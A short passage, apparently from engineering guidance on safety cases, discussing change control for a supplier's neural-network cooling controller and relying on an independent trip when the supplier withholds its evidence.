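Control over changes matters most when a model runs on the supplier's computers. Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier can update such a model without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one the safety case covers. The cooling network avoids this problem if it runs on the owner's hardware with no remote updates.

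If the supplier refuses to share its evidence for the network, the owner can test the network as a black box, take no credit for the results in the safety case, and rely on a trip that can protect the vessel even if the network often loses control. The owner can still use its own tests to compare the network with a conventional controller. The owner should not buy a trip from a supplier who won't disclose the evidence for it, because nothing else protects the vessel if the trip fails.
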